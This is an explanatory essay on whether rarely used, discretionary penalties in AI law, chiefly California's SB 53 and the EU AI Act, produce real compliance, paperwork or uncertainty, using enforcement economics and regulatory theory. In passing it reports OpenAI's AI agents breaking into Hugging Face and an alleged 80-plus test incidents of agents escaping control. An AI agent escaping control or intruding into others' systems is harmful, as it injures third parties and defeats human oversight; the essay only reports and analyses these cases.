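# Does discretionary enforcement of AI rules produce compliance or uncertainty?

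## What is latent, discretionary enforcement?

Many rules for artificial intelligence carry penalties that officials have seldom or never imposed. One example is California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's Attorney General may sue to collect it.

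Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a dispute that began within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. A developer in that position is bound by a rule it wrote itself and could be fined for breaking it, but it cannot tell whether anyone will act. It might obey anyway, produce the documents without changing what it does, guess at what the rule means, or become vulnerable to pressure from the official who can sue it.

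### Latent and discretionary are separate properties

Enforcement of a rule is latent when the rule carries a penalty that someone could impose but has seldom or never imposed. It is discretionary when an official, or the owner of the rule, may choose whether, when and against whom to act. The two often occur together, but either can exist alone. Traffic police stop speeding drivers every day but choose which cars to stop, so enforcement of the speed limit is discretionary but not latent. If a tax office's computer adds a fixed surcharge to every late return, and no official has any say over it, enforcement is not discretionary, but it is latent if everyone in the town has always filed on time.

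SB 53 gives the Attorney General discretion over enforcement indirectly. Its penalty section provides that a developer in breach "shall be subject to" a civil penalty, which reads as mandatory, but the next subsection allows only him to sue for it. If he declines, a rival or a watchdog can complain in public but cannot sue in his place.

A penalty can also stay latent while the official who controls it enforces other laws. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and seeks to end a public nuisance.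 Xinhua's account does not mention SB 53. On that account, Bonta used his discretion to choose which law to invoke as well as whom to sue, and the suit is not evidence that anyone has enforced SB 53.

Latent enforcement also differs from having no power to punish. For example, the European Union's AI Act placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explained that the power to fine them was not due to begin until August 2026.

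Selective enforcement is narrower than discretion: it means acting against some violators and not against others who did the same thing. OpenAI came close to alleging it in November, when a spokesperson said that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs may well have recognised that agents can misbehave, but the enforcement is selective only if their agents also broke into somebody else's servers, after similar precautions, and the Attorney General did not act.

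### Compliance in substance and compliance on paper

A company can comply with a rule in substance, by changing the conduct that the rule-makers wanted to change, or only on paper, by producing the required documents and leaving that conduct alone. SB 53 leaves room for both. A framework must cover ten topics, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a competent lawyer could write something on each without any engineer working differently. The law constrains conduct by requiring developers to follow their frameworks, but a developer may rewrite a framework that no longer matches its conduct if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicating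 honestly about it.

For a disclosure law, though, documents are part of the goal. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If so, candid and informative documents are part of what the legislature wanted, and paper compliance means producing documents that are complete but uninformative.

Outsiders will struggle to see the difference. According to Xinhua, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which autonomous agents escaped its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. No court has tested that allegation, and the gap does not by itself show that the law required OpenAI to publish the rest. But if the numbers are right, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

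### Legal uncertainty and enforcement uncertainty

Legal uncertainty is not knowing what a rule requires, while enforcement uncertainty is not knowing whether anyone will detect and punish a breach. For example, a driver can know the speed limit but not whether a camera will catch them speeding.

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, involved both. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against model behavior such as deception and sabotage at the "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and the company's chief executive said this model was the first to reach that level. OpenAI responded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It judged that the model lacked such autonomy but conceded that it has no definitive way to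 measure autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought they were clear.

This is an odd sort of legal uncertainty, because the party pleading it wrote the text. Companies can usually blame vague wording on the legislature. Here the developer could have removed the doubt by amending its framework before the release, as the Midas Project pointed out, and it has some incentive not to, since loose wording widens the range of conduct that it can defend. The statute adds a cushion of its own. It bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and that the developer made in good faith. (The exemption covers statements only. It does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.)

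Enforcers, by contrast, have some control over enforcement uncertainty. In February the California Attorney General's office would not discuss investigations, but by the autumn it was publicising them. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Such announcements affect the expected penalty, which is the chance that a company will incur a penalty multiplied by the penalty's size. The maximum fine did not change between February and October, but developers could reasonably revise their estimates of how likely they were to be investigated.

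The two uncertainties also reinforce each other. Vague words become clear largely through court rulings and settlements, so a rule that nobody enforces tends to stay unclear.

### Four possible results of an unenforced rule

Obedience is compliance in substance without any penalty having been imposed. The best sign of it is a change that hurts the company's business, such as a delayed release, made after the rule takes effect and not made by similar companies the rule doesn't cover. SB 53 allows a rough comparison. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and reserves its heavier duties, including publishing a framework, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Few companies are on either side of that line, so the comparison will never be strong. The existence of a framework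 is also weak evidence of obedience, since OpenAI and others had published theirs years before the law required it.

If discretionary enforcement produces only paperwork, companies will publish documents on time without changing their testing, staffing or release decisions. Amending a framework after a release to match what the company has already done would be another sign. A company can also fail to produce the paperwork. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second accusation from the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. Outsiders can check for a missing document far more easily than for a missing internal safeguard, which suggests that public complaints will overrepresent paperwork breaches.

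When companies have to guess what a rule means, those with similar models interpret it differently. One holds back a product that the rule permits, while another releases one that it forbids. A reasonable test is whether these differences narrow once a court or regulator settles the meaning. If they do not, confusion about the rule was probably not the cause.

Leverage means using the threat of enforcement to obtain something the rule does not require. A concession on an unrelated subject, followed by a decision not to proceed, fits this pattern. Milder cases are harder to classify. Christoph notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has said it will place more trust in companies that sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and send more information requests to those that do not. The law does not require companies to sign, but the prospect of closer scrutiny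 gives them a reason to. However, the code covers the same duties as the law, so this looks more like a regulator saving effort than one extracting a concession.

These results can occur together in one company. A developer might follow the parts of a rule it understands, guess at the rest, and file well-prepared documents covering both.

### The main kinds of AI rule

The rules differ in who wrote them and who may enforce them. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires a bias audit of automated tools employers use to screen candidates. Platform terms are the conditions the owner of an app store or model service sets for the developers who depend on it.

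| Rule | Who wrote it | Who may enforce it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Companies, sometimes at a government's urging | Nobody directly | None for the breach itself |
| Company safety frameworks, where no statute makes them binding | The developer | The developer | None in law |
| Platform terms | The platform's owner | The platform's owner | Loss of access to the platform |
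| New York City's hiring law | The city council | The city's consumer and worker protection department | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, with each developer writing its own framework | The Attorney General alone | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | The EU's legislature | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

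The sums are not directly comparable, because two of them apply per violation and it is not yet clear how a court would count violations of SB 53. Still, $1 million is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which that law classes a developer as "large", while the AI Act's maximum is 3% of revenue. Christoph puts the European maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

"Nobody directly" also needs qualifying, because a voluntary promise that misleads the public can fall under general consumer law. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He seeks a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law of $2,500 per proven violation by each defendant, along with restitution and the surrender of profits. A promise that no AI statute covers may therefore have more consequences than it seemed to when the company made it.

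### Why enforcers have a choice at all

No enforcer can pursue every breach, and the AI enforcers are starting with few staff. Christoph describes the European unit that oversees the riskiest general-purpose models as small for its task, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) noted in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that, less than two months before SB 53 took effect, the state's Attorney General was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Ordering such an office to prosecute every violation would change little, because its staff would still have to decide which cases to pursue first.

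Breaches also differ enormously in the harm they do. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a list of the languages the model supports and a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes mass casualties and damage of $1 billion or more. Omitting either one is a failure to publish a compliant document, and the same section caps the penalty for both at $1 million. The amount depends on severity, but an Attorney General with a limited number of lawyers would do better to ignore the missing languages, and few people would call that favouritism.

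Lawmakers cannot foresee every case that AI rules will need to cover. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that they should begin with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology, and counts three states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. This approach lets companies write the details. Lawmakers can also let officials choose which cases to pursue, and California needed that discretion within a year. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and the Attorney General turned to much older and broader law.

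Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update key definitions, such as "frontier model," by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The final version removed that power. A different department may now recommend changes, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The Attorney General, who decides whether to sue, therefore cannot adjust in advance which models and companies the law covers. When a case falls outside the law, he can only wait for the legislature or find another statute.

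## When does it pay to obey a rule that is rarely enforced?

A company that has never seen a rule enforced can still compare the cost of obeying it with the likely cost of breaking it. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) built an economic theory of law enforcement on that comparison. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same motives as other people but different costs and benefits, so the theory applies to tax evasion as much as to burglary.

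### The expected-penalty condition

For a firm that cares only about profit and is indifferent to risk, the theory reduces to one condition. The firm complies if

*p* × *F* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it will incur a penalty if it breaks the rule, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *c* is the cost of complying. The left side is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by *F* shows how likely enforcement has to be: *p* must exceed *c* / *F*.

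Take an invented AI developer that would have to spend $20 million on extra testing to obey a rule.

- Suppose the law caps the penalty at $1 million. Then *c* / *F* is 20, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, no amount of enforcement makes compliance pay.
- Suppose instead that the fine is 3% of turnover and the developer's turnover is $20 billion. Then *F* is $600 million, and a chance of about 3.3%, or one in thirty, is enough.

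These caps resemble those in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, though a real penalty could be far below the maximum. The $1 million result also assumes a court finds only one violation. If it found 50 and imposed the maximum for each, the penalty would be $50 million, and a 40% chance of enforcement would be enough to make compliance worthwhile.

A low cap can still change some behavior. If the developer puts the chance of enforcement at 10%, the expected penalty under the $1 million cap is $100,000. That justifies publishing a missing report that costs $50,000 to write, but not $20 million of testing. Since a missing report is easier to spot than a skipped test, *p* is probably higher for the report. A profit-seeking firm facing a low cap will therefore tend to publish the required reports but skip expensive tests, even without any bad faith.

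Becker's theory gives an argument for latent enforcement. If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of *p* and *F* matters to them. A state can halve the chance of punishment, double the fine, and deter the same number of offences. Catching people costs money, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another, so the cheapest policy is an enormous fine that the state hardly ever imposes. An enforcer whose fines are capped at a low level can't use this policy.

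Whether it pays to obey also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Becker cited a common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and showed that in his theory this implies offenders like taking risks. Estimates for seven American felonies, including robbery and car theft, usually fitted that pattern, though they are weak evidence about AI companies. If a company's managers do like risk, a remote chance of a huge fine will deter them less than the simple condition implies.

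When nobody has ever imposed a penalty, a firm has no past cases from which to estimate *p*. In the turnover example, a developer that guesses 2% ignores the rule and one that guesses 5% obeys it. Two companies in identical positions could therefore behave in opposite ways, and both could be acting rationally.

### Why firms comply more than low fines predict

American firms complied with environmental rules more often than Becker's condition would predict. *Regulatory Dealing*, by the economists Heyes and Rickman, reports that firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the violators it did pursue faced expected penalties that were small compared with the cost of complying.

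Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out his model and tested it in a laboratory. It works as follows:

1. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily.
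2. When an inspection of a firm in the lenient group uncovers a violation, the regulator fines the firm and moves it to the strict group.
3. When an inspection of a firm in the strict group finds that it is complying, the regulator may move it back.
4. A breach therefore costs a firm some of its future freedom as well as a fine, and compliance can buy that freedom back.

A firm can gain by obeying a rule even when complying costs more than the expected fine, if compliance can move it to a group with lighter enforcement. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, the lenient group had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while the strict group had a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Suppose complying costs 200 per round. The expected fine in the strict group is only 150, so a firm looking one round ahead would break the rule. But a firm that complies has a 45% chance of returning to the lenient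 group (a 50% chance of inspection, then a 90% chance of release). There it can break the rule and pay an average of 10 per round in fines.

Assume that each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, as in the experiment. For a firm now in the strict group, breaking the rule forever costs 1,500 in expected fines. Complying until release, and breaking the rule whenever it is in the lenient group, costs about 877. The firm should comply while the regulator is watching it closely. If the chance of release after a clean inspection falls from 90% to 10%, this strategy costs about 1,737 and the firm should give up on complying. (Economists call the effect "enforcement leverage", but the regulator is asking only for what the rule requires, so it isn't leverage in the sense of using a threat to obtain something else.)

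In the model, a firm in the lenient group breaks the rule every time unless compliance is very cheap. The model therefore explains compliance by firms that are already under scrutiny, but explains little about firms that regulators have never looked at. It also requires regulators to actually maintain a strict group. An AI developer would have to believe that one proven breach would lead to years of frequent inspections, and an office with a handful of technical staff may struggle to make that threat credible.

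In the experiment, 114 students each made 61 choices about whether to comply, for payments that averaged around $13. When complying cost 200 and the chance of release was high, the strict group complied 63% of the time and the lenient group 11%. When the chance of release was low, the strict group's compliance fell to 51%, although Harrington's model predicts that it would fall to zero. The students responded to the incentives in the direction that the model predicts, but less sharply. For example, the model predicts no compliance when complying cost 375, but students in the strict group with a high chance of release still complied 36% of the time.

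Cason and Gangadharan fitted these results with a model in which people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. They found no sign that risk aversion explained the extra compliance. If companies behave the same way, a change in enforcement will shift the odds of compliance gradually, with no clear threshold at which everyone starts to obey.

Harrington assumed that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that his results may not hold without those assumptions. This matters for AI because only the developer has a good idea of what it would lose by delaying a model. Shimshack and Ward (2019) question whether regulators should escalate penalties at all. Punishing a frequent violator's next breach more harshly than an infrequent violator's might not be the best way to minimize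 violations with limited resources, because the result also depends on how each kind of firm responds.

Heyes and Rickman explain the original puzzle differently. In their model, the agency tolerates breaches in some contexts in return for better compliance in others. An outsider who saw only the tolerated breaches would conclude that enforcement was weak and miss the compliance gained elsewhere. This trade is closer to leverage than Harrington's mechanism is, although the tolerated breaches and the improved compliance both concern duties the firm already has.

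### When the firm does not know how much is enough

So far this section has treated compliance as a yes-or-no choice, but many duties are matters of degree, such as how carefully to test a model, and the firm may not know where a court will draw the line. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty has two opposing effects on firms. A careless firm might escape liability, which weakens its incentive to take care. But each extra bit of care also reduces the chance of liability, which gives the firm a reason to do more than the law is likely to demand. Earlier deterrence models typically missed this second effect because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the amount of policing and not on how bad the conduct was.

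In an invented example, a firm pays 1 for each unit of care, plus a fixed penalty of 200 if its care falls short of the legal standard. The firm doesn't know the standard but believes it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 100. A vaguer rule has a larger standard deviation. The firm chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected penalty.

| Standard deviation | Chance of enforcement after a breach | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of the best attempt to comply | Care the firm chooses |
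|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 200 | 114 | 112 |
| 20 | 100% | 200 | 143 | 133 |
| 50 | 100% | 195 | 182 | 148 |
| 100 | 100% | 168 | No attempt is worthwhile | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 100 | 112 | 0 |

With a standard deviation of 5, the firm takes more care than the rule requires. Raising care from 100 to 112 costs 12, but it reduces the chance of falling short from 50% to about 1%, which saves about 98 in expected penalties. As the rule becomes vaguer, the firm needs a larger margin to be safe, and its care rises to almost 150. At a standard deviation of about 60, it stops taking any care at all. When the standard deviation is 100, one more unit of care never lowers the chance of a penalty by more than 0.4 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 and costs 1.

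The last row adds enforcement uncertainty. At a 50% chance of enforcement, doing nothing costs 100 on average and the best attempt to comply costs about 112, so the firm stops complying. Its care drops abruptly, from about 110 units when the chance of enforcement is 57% to none when it is 55%. If the firm had known that the standard was exactly 100, any chance above 50% would have been enough to make it comply. The vague rule therefore needs a higher chance of enforcement than a precise one, which is a drawback if the regulator left it vague to keep its options open.

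The point at which compliance drops sharply depends on the firm's costs and on the fixed penalty, so it would differ for firms with different costs. But the example shows why uncertainty can make companies cautious in some cases and lead them to ignore the law in others.

The size of the penalty for a slight violation also matters. Calfee and Craswell compared a penalty covering all the harm a firm causes with one covering only the harm beyond what the law allows. Under the narrower penalty, a firm that falls slightly short pays almost nothing, so a safety margin has little value and firms can only do too little. Under the broader penalty, the same shortfall is expensive, so firms may do too much, and more so if they are averse to risk.

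Regulators could adjust either the penalty or the standard. In the example, no fixed penalty produces exactly 100 units of care, because the firm gives up entirely before the excess disappears. Centering the standard on 88 would work, since the firm would add its margin of 12 to reach 100. But a regulator would need to know how uncertain firms are, and Calfee and Craswell warned that little is known about how changing the official standard changes the spread of outcomes in court.

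Discretion creates another risk for firms when enforcers go after the worst cases. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) concludes that more legal uncertainty harms firms if larger deviations from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. Securities regulators, for example, are more likely to pursue a company that overstates its earnings by 30% than one that overstates them by 10%, according to Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*. Under a vague standard, a company that aimed to stay near the line could find that it had flagrantly crossed it. Loose wording in its own framework is therefore a risk as well as a defense for a developer like OpenAI, at least when someone else decides how to interpret the text.

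### Rules and standards

Lawmakers choose how much of this uncertainty to create. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content an adjudicator sets afterwards. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards take more work to use because every driver and every court has to work it out again. Kaplow adds that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a standard that will be defined only after they act.

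Lawmakers have reason to use rules for conduct that many people repeat and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. By that reasoning, frontier AI is a good candidate for standards, because it has only a few developers and their models change from month to month.

But that case for standards depends on someone eventually adjudicating. If nobody enforces a standard, the lawmaker avoids the work of deciding its content in advance, and nobody does that work later. A company that wants to comply can still follow an unenforced rule, because its content is already specified. Lawmakers who expect little enforcement therefore have a reason to write more precisely than Kaplow's comparison would otherwise suggest, even if they have to update the text more often.

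*Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) defends vagueness on different grounds. A single known standard makes firms with very different costs bunch at the same level of care, whereas uncertainty about what a court will decide leads firms for which care is expensive to take less of it. This can be better when one level of care doesn't suit everyone. Uncertain firms also guess what is "reasonable" from their own circumstances. A laboratory that can test cheaply will assume that others can too, and so expect a court to demand more testing.

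The argument is appealing, but it relies on firms expecting a penalty if they fall short. In the invented example, halving the chance of enforcement eliminated care. There is also a reason not to want the spread in AI, because a developer that finds safeguards expensive does not necessarily have a less dangerous model.

### What experiments on uncertain penalties found

Calfee and Craswell studied what happens when firms don't know what the law requires. In a separate line of research, researchers tell people exactly what the offence is but make the punishment uncertain.

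Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, held the expected sanction constant in laboratory experiments and varied whether participants knew the sanction's size and the probability of incurring it. Uncertainty about either increased deterrence. Under Becker's condition, this uncertainty should not affect people who are indifferent to risk.

DeAngelo and Charness (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Deterrence, Expected Cost, Uncertainty and Voting*, using a game about speeding. Participants voted on how enforcement should work and then chose whether to speed. They sped less when the expected cost of speeding rose, as Becker would predict, and also when they were unsure which enforcement regime applied.

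*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Uruguay's tax authority, that sent letters to more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters gave information about the chance of an audit and the penalty for evasion, with figures that varied at random. Firms that received information about audits then paid more tax. But the difference between firms told of a high audit probability and those told of a low one did not match what the standard theory predicts. The paper's explanation is that a message about audits frightens people, much as a scarecrow frightens birds, and they then give little thought to the actual odds.

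The studies agree that enforcement can deter by more than its expected value, but disagree about whether people calculate that value. The speeding players responded to expected cost, as did Cason and Gangadharan's students, at least roughly, while the Uruguayan firms mostly responded to the reminder. One possible reason is that laboratory participants see the probabilities on a screen and experience the consequences within minutes, whereas a shop owner gets a letter from the tax office and has many other concerns.

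Frontier developers are probably somewhere in between. They have lawyers who can estimate an expected penalty, but those lawyers have almost no data on a new law. If the scarecrow explanation applies to these companies, a public warning could change their conduct before any fine does. Warnings might also stop working once companies notice that no enforcement follows. One round of letters isn't enough to show whether that would happen.

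None of these results shows that vague duties improve compliance, because the duties involved were clear. Players in the speeding experiment knew what counted as speeding, and the tax on a sale does not depend on what a court later thinks is reasonable. A regulator applying the laboratory findings would state the duty clearly but not announce when it planned to inspect.

### Costs outside the fine

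A breach can be expensive even if no official acts. Let *q* be the chance that the breach becomes public and *L* the resulting loss of business, staff and reputation, plus any private lawsuits. The firm then complies if

*p* × *F* + *q* × *L* > *c*

The developer in the earlier example faces a $20 million testing bill and a $1 million cap on fines. If exposure would cost it 1% of its $20 billion turnover, or $200 million, a 10% chance of exposure is enough to make the testing worthwhile, even if there is no chance of a fine. This may be the most plausible reason for a large company to take a small penalty seriously. Journalists, former employees and watchdog groups can therefore do part of the enforcer's work, since *q* depends on them.

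*L* is much harder to estimate than a fine. A bank buying an AI system might drop a supplier that had broken a safety law, and engineers who care about safety might leave. But customers may not care about a missing risk assessment, or may prefer the company that released its model first, in which case the breach wins it business. *L* also covers only conduct that outsiders can see, so a company worried about its reputation has a reason to disclose less about its conduct as well as to improve it.

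Cason and Gangadharan mention other motives for compliance. Some people dislike breaking the law. A firm might also comply to encourage regulators to impose the same standard on the whole industry, which would raise its rivals' costs. This could appeal to a developer that already spends heavily on safety.

Penalties can weaken that last motive. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, reviews evidence that financial incentives can crowd out a manager's own wish to obey the law or cooperate, particularly when the amounts are small. It also cites research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement styles reduced compliance. A fine can therefore deter violations but also weaken the wish to comply, and the net effect is worst when the fine is small. In principle, a $1 million penalty could work less well than no penalty if managers at a company with billions in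 revenue came to see it as the price of skipping a safeguard. There is no direct evidence that AI companies think this way.

### When AI makes compliance cheaper

AI itself could reduce *c*, the remaining term in the condition. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI agents will take over many compliance tasks, such as testing models, compiling transparency reports, monitoring for incidents and corresponding with regulators. If automation cut the invented developer's testing bill from $20 million to $2 million, the chance of enforcement needed to make compliance pay under the turnover-based fine would fall from 3.3% to 0.33%. Under the $1 million cap, compliance would still not pay, even if enforcement were certain. The bill would have to fall below $1 million, and at $500,000 the chance of enforcement would have to be above 50%.

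The savings will be uneven. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as producing required paperwork, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product. Agents can help with both, since they can search for flaws in a model as well as write the report. But *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists costs that automation would not remove, including physical security for a data center, tests that need human participants, and waiting periods. Its example of a waiting period is a rule that forbids a developer to distribute the weights of its most advanced models for six months.

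Delay could easily be the largest cost of compliance. Suppose a new model would bring in 10% of the developer's $20 billion turnover. Six months without it costs $1 billion in revenue, if customers go elsewhere and don't come back. That is more than the $600 million fine, so the fine alone would not justify the wait even if enforcement were certain. As AI makes reports and routine tests cheaper, firms should become more willing to do them, but holding back a product will cost as much as before. The gap between compliance on paper and in substance might therefore grow.

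The law professor Paul Ohm expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero for most regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier think automation will leave more of the cost in place than he expects, and add that lawmakers must still decide what to do before compliance becomes cheap. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once automated compliance is good and cheap enough. In their illustration, a duty would begin a month after an official determined that a tool could identify the models covered by the duty, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a price of at most $10,000 per model. They acknowledge the danger that the risky capabilities could arrive before the tool does.

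O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators might inspect firms less often if they use approved compliance tools properly. In Harrington's terms, this would put those firms in the lenient group, where the incentive to comply is weakest. The idea is sensible only if the tool catches breaches that an inspector would have caught and the firm can't mislead it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept both points and would deny the benefit to firms that give the tool incomplete or misleading information, but somebody would still have to check whether a firm had done so.

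## Can a penalty held in reserve bring about cooperation?

A regulator that deals with the same firm for years can base its treatment of the firm on past behavior. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) built a theory of enforcement around this, advising regulators to start with persuasion, escalate to penalties if a firm does not cooperate, and ease off once it does. If they are right, a severe penalty can influence firms even when officials almost never impose it, because it gives firms a reason to listen at the persuasion stage.

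### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, in which the size of each level represents how much enforcement happens there. One version, which they thought might suit workplace safety or environmental regulation, has six levels, starting from the bottom:

1. The regulator tries to persuade the firm to fix the problem.
2. It sends a warning letter.
3. It imposes a civil fine.
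4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It shuts down the plant or suspends the firm's license.
6. It revokes the license permanently.

The regulator moves up a level only if the level below fails, so most cases should end at the bottom. This saves money, since a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. It also preserves goodwill. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite found that profit-making homes often agreed to costly changes even where the regulator never took legal action. Managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Treating such managers as suspects can make them resentful and more interested in beating the regulator than in complying. Frequent punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, which officials then try to close with ever more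 specific rules.

But some firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Chester Bowles, who worked at the agency that controlled American prices during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These figures were his impression, not a measurement, but if they are roughly right, the penalty at the top of the pyramid matters most to firms that will never face it, because it assures them that their competitors won't get away with cheating.

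That penalty has to be believable as well as severe. Some regulators have only one serious power, such as taking a television station off the air. They can't use it for an ordinary breach without an outcry, and the station knows that. Smaller penalties in between solve this problem by always giving the regulator a plausible next step. Ayres and Braithwaite accused OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, of the opposite mistake. Its inspectors handed out petty fines with no serious penalty to back them up, which destroyed cooperation and did little to deter violations.

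Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian regulators and found that one group had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. For example, the central bank could take over private banks but relied on quiet pressure. The study couldn't measure whether these regulators achieved more than the others, so it shows only that great power and a gentle style often go together. Some regulators also make themselves look more powerful than they are. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors hinted that prosecution would have terrible consequences, although the actual fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in the United States, where firms are quicker to go to court.

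When a penalty goes unused, it is therefore hard to tell whether firms are complying because they take it seriously or ignoring the rule because they don't.

### Why a selfish firm might cooperate

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to explain why a profit-seeking firm wouldn't simply take advantage of a friendly regulator. In the example, a company can comply with a pollution rule or evade it, while the regulator can be flexible or insist on the letter of the law. The table shows what the company pays each year and how much pollution the regulator prevents.

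| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Scholz based two of these outcomes on real cases in California. In one, a company and its regulator agreed on changes to production that cost less than the legally required equipment and reduced emissions more. In the other, the two sides fought for years, and then the company installed the smallest legal device and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

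If the two sides meet only once, the company will probably evade and the regulator will probably be strict. Evading saves the company $1 million whatever the regulator does, and being strict prevents another 25 tons whatever the company does. This puts them in the bottom right cell, although both would prefer the top left one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated meetings can change the result. Suppose the regulator plays "tit for tat": it is flexible in the first year, and after that it is strict only if the company evaded in the year before. Let *w* be how much the company values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, allowing for the chance that there will be no next year. The company's total costs, in millions of dollars, are then

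- always comply: 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 / (1 − *w*)
- always evade: 1 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*)

Complying is cheaper than evading, or than alternating between the two, if *w* is above 0.5. Scholz put *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, so complying costs $10 million and evading costs $13 million. The company therefore cooperates even without goodwill, and the regulator never has to be strict.

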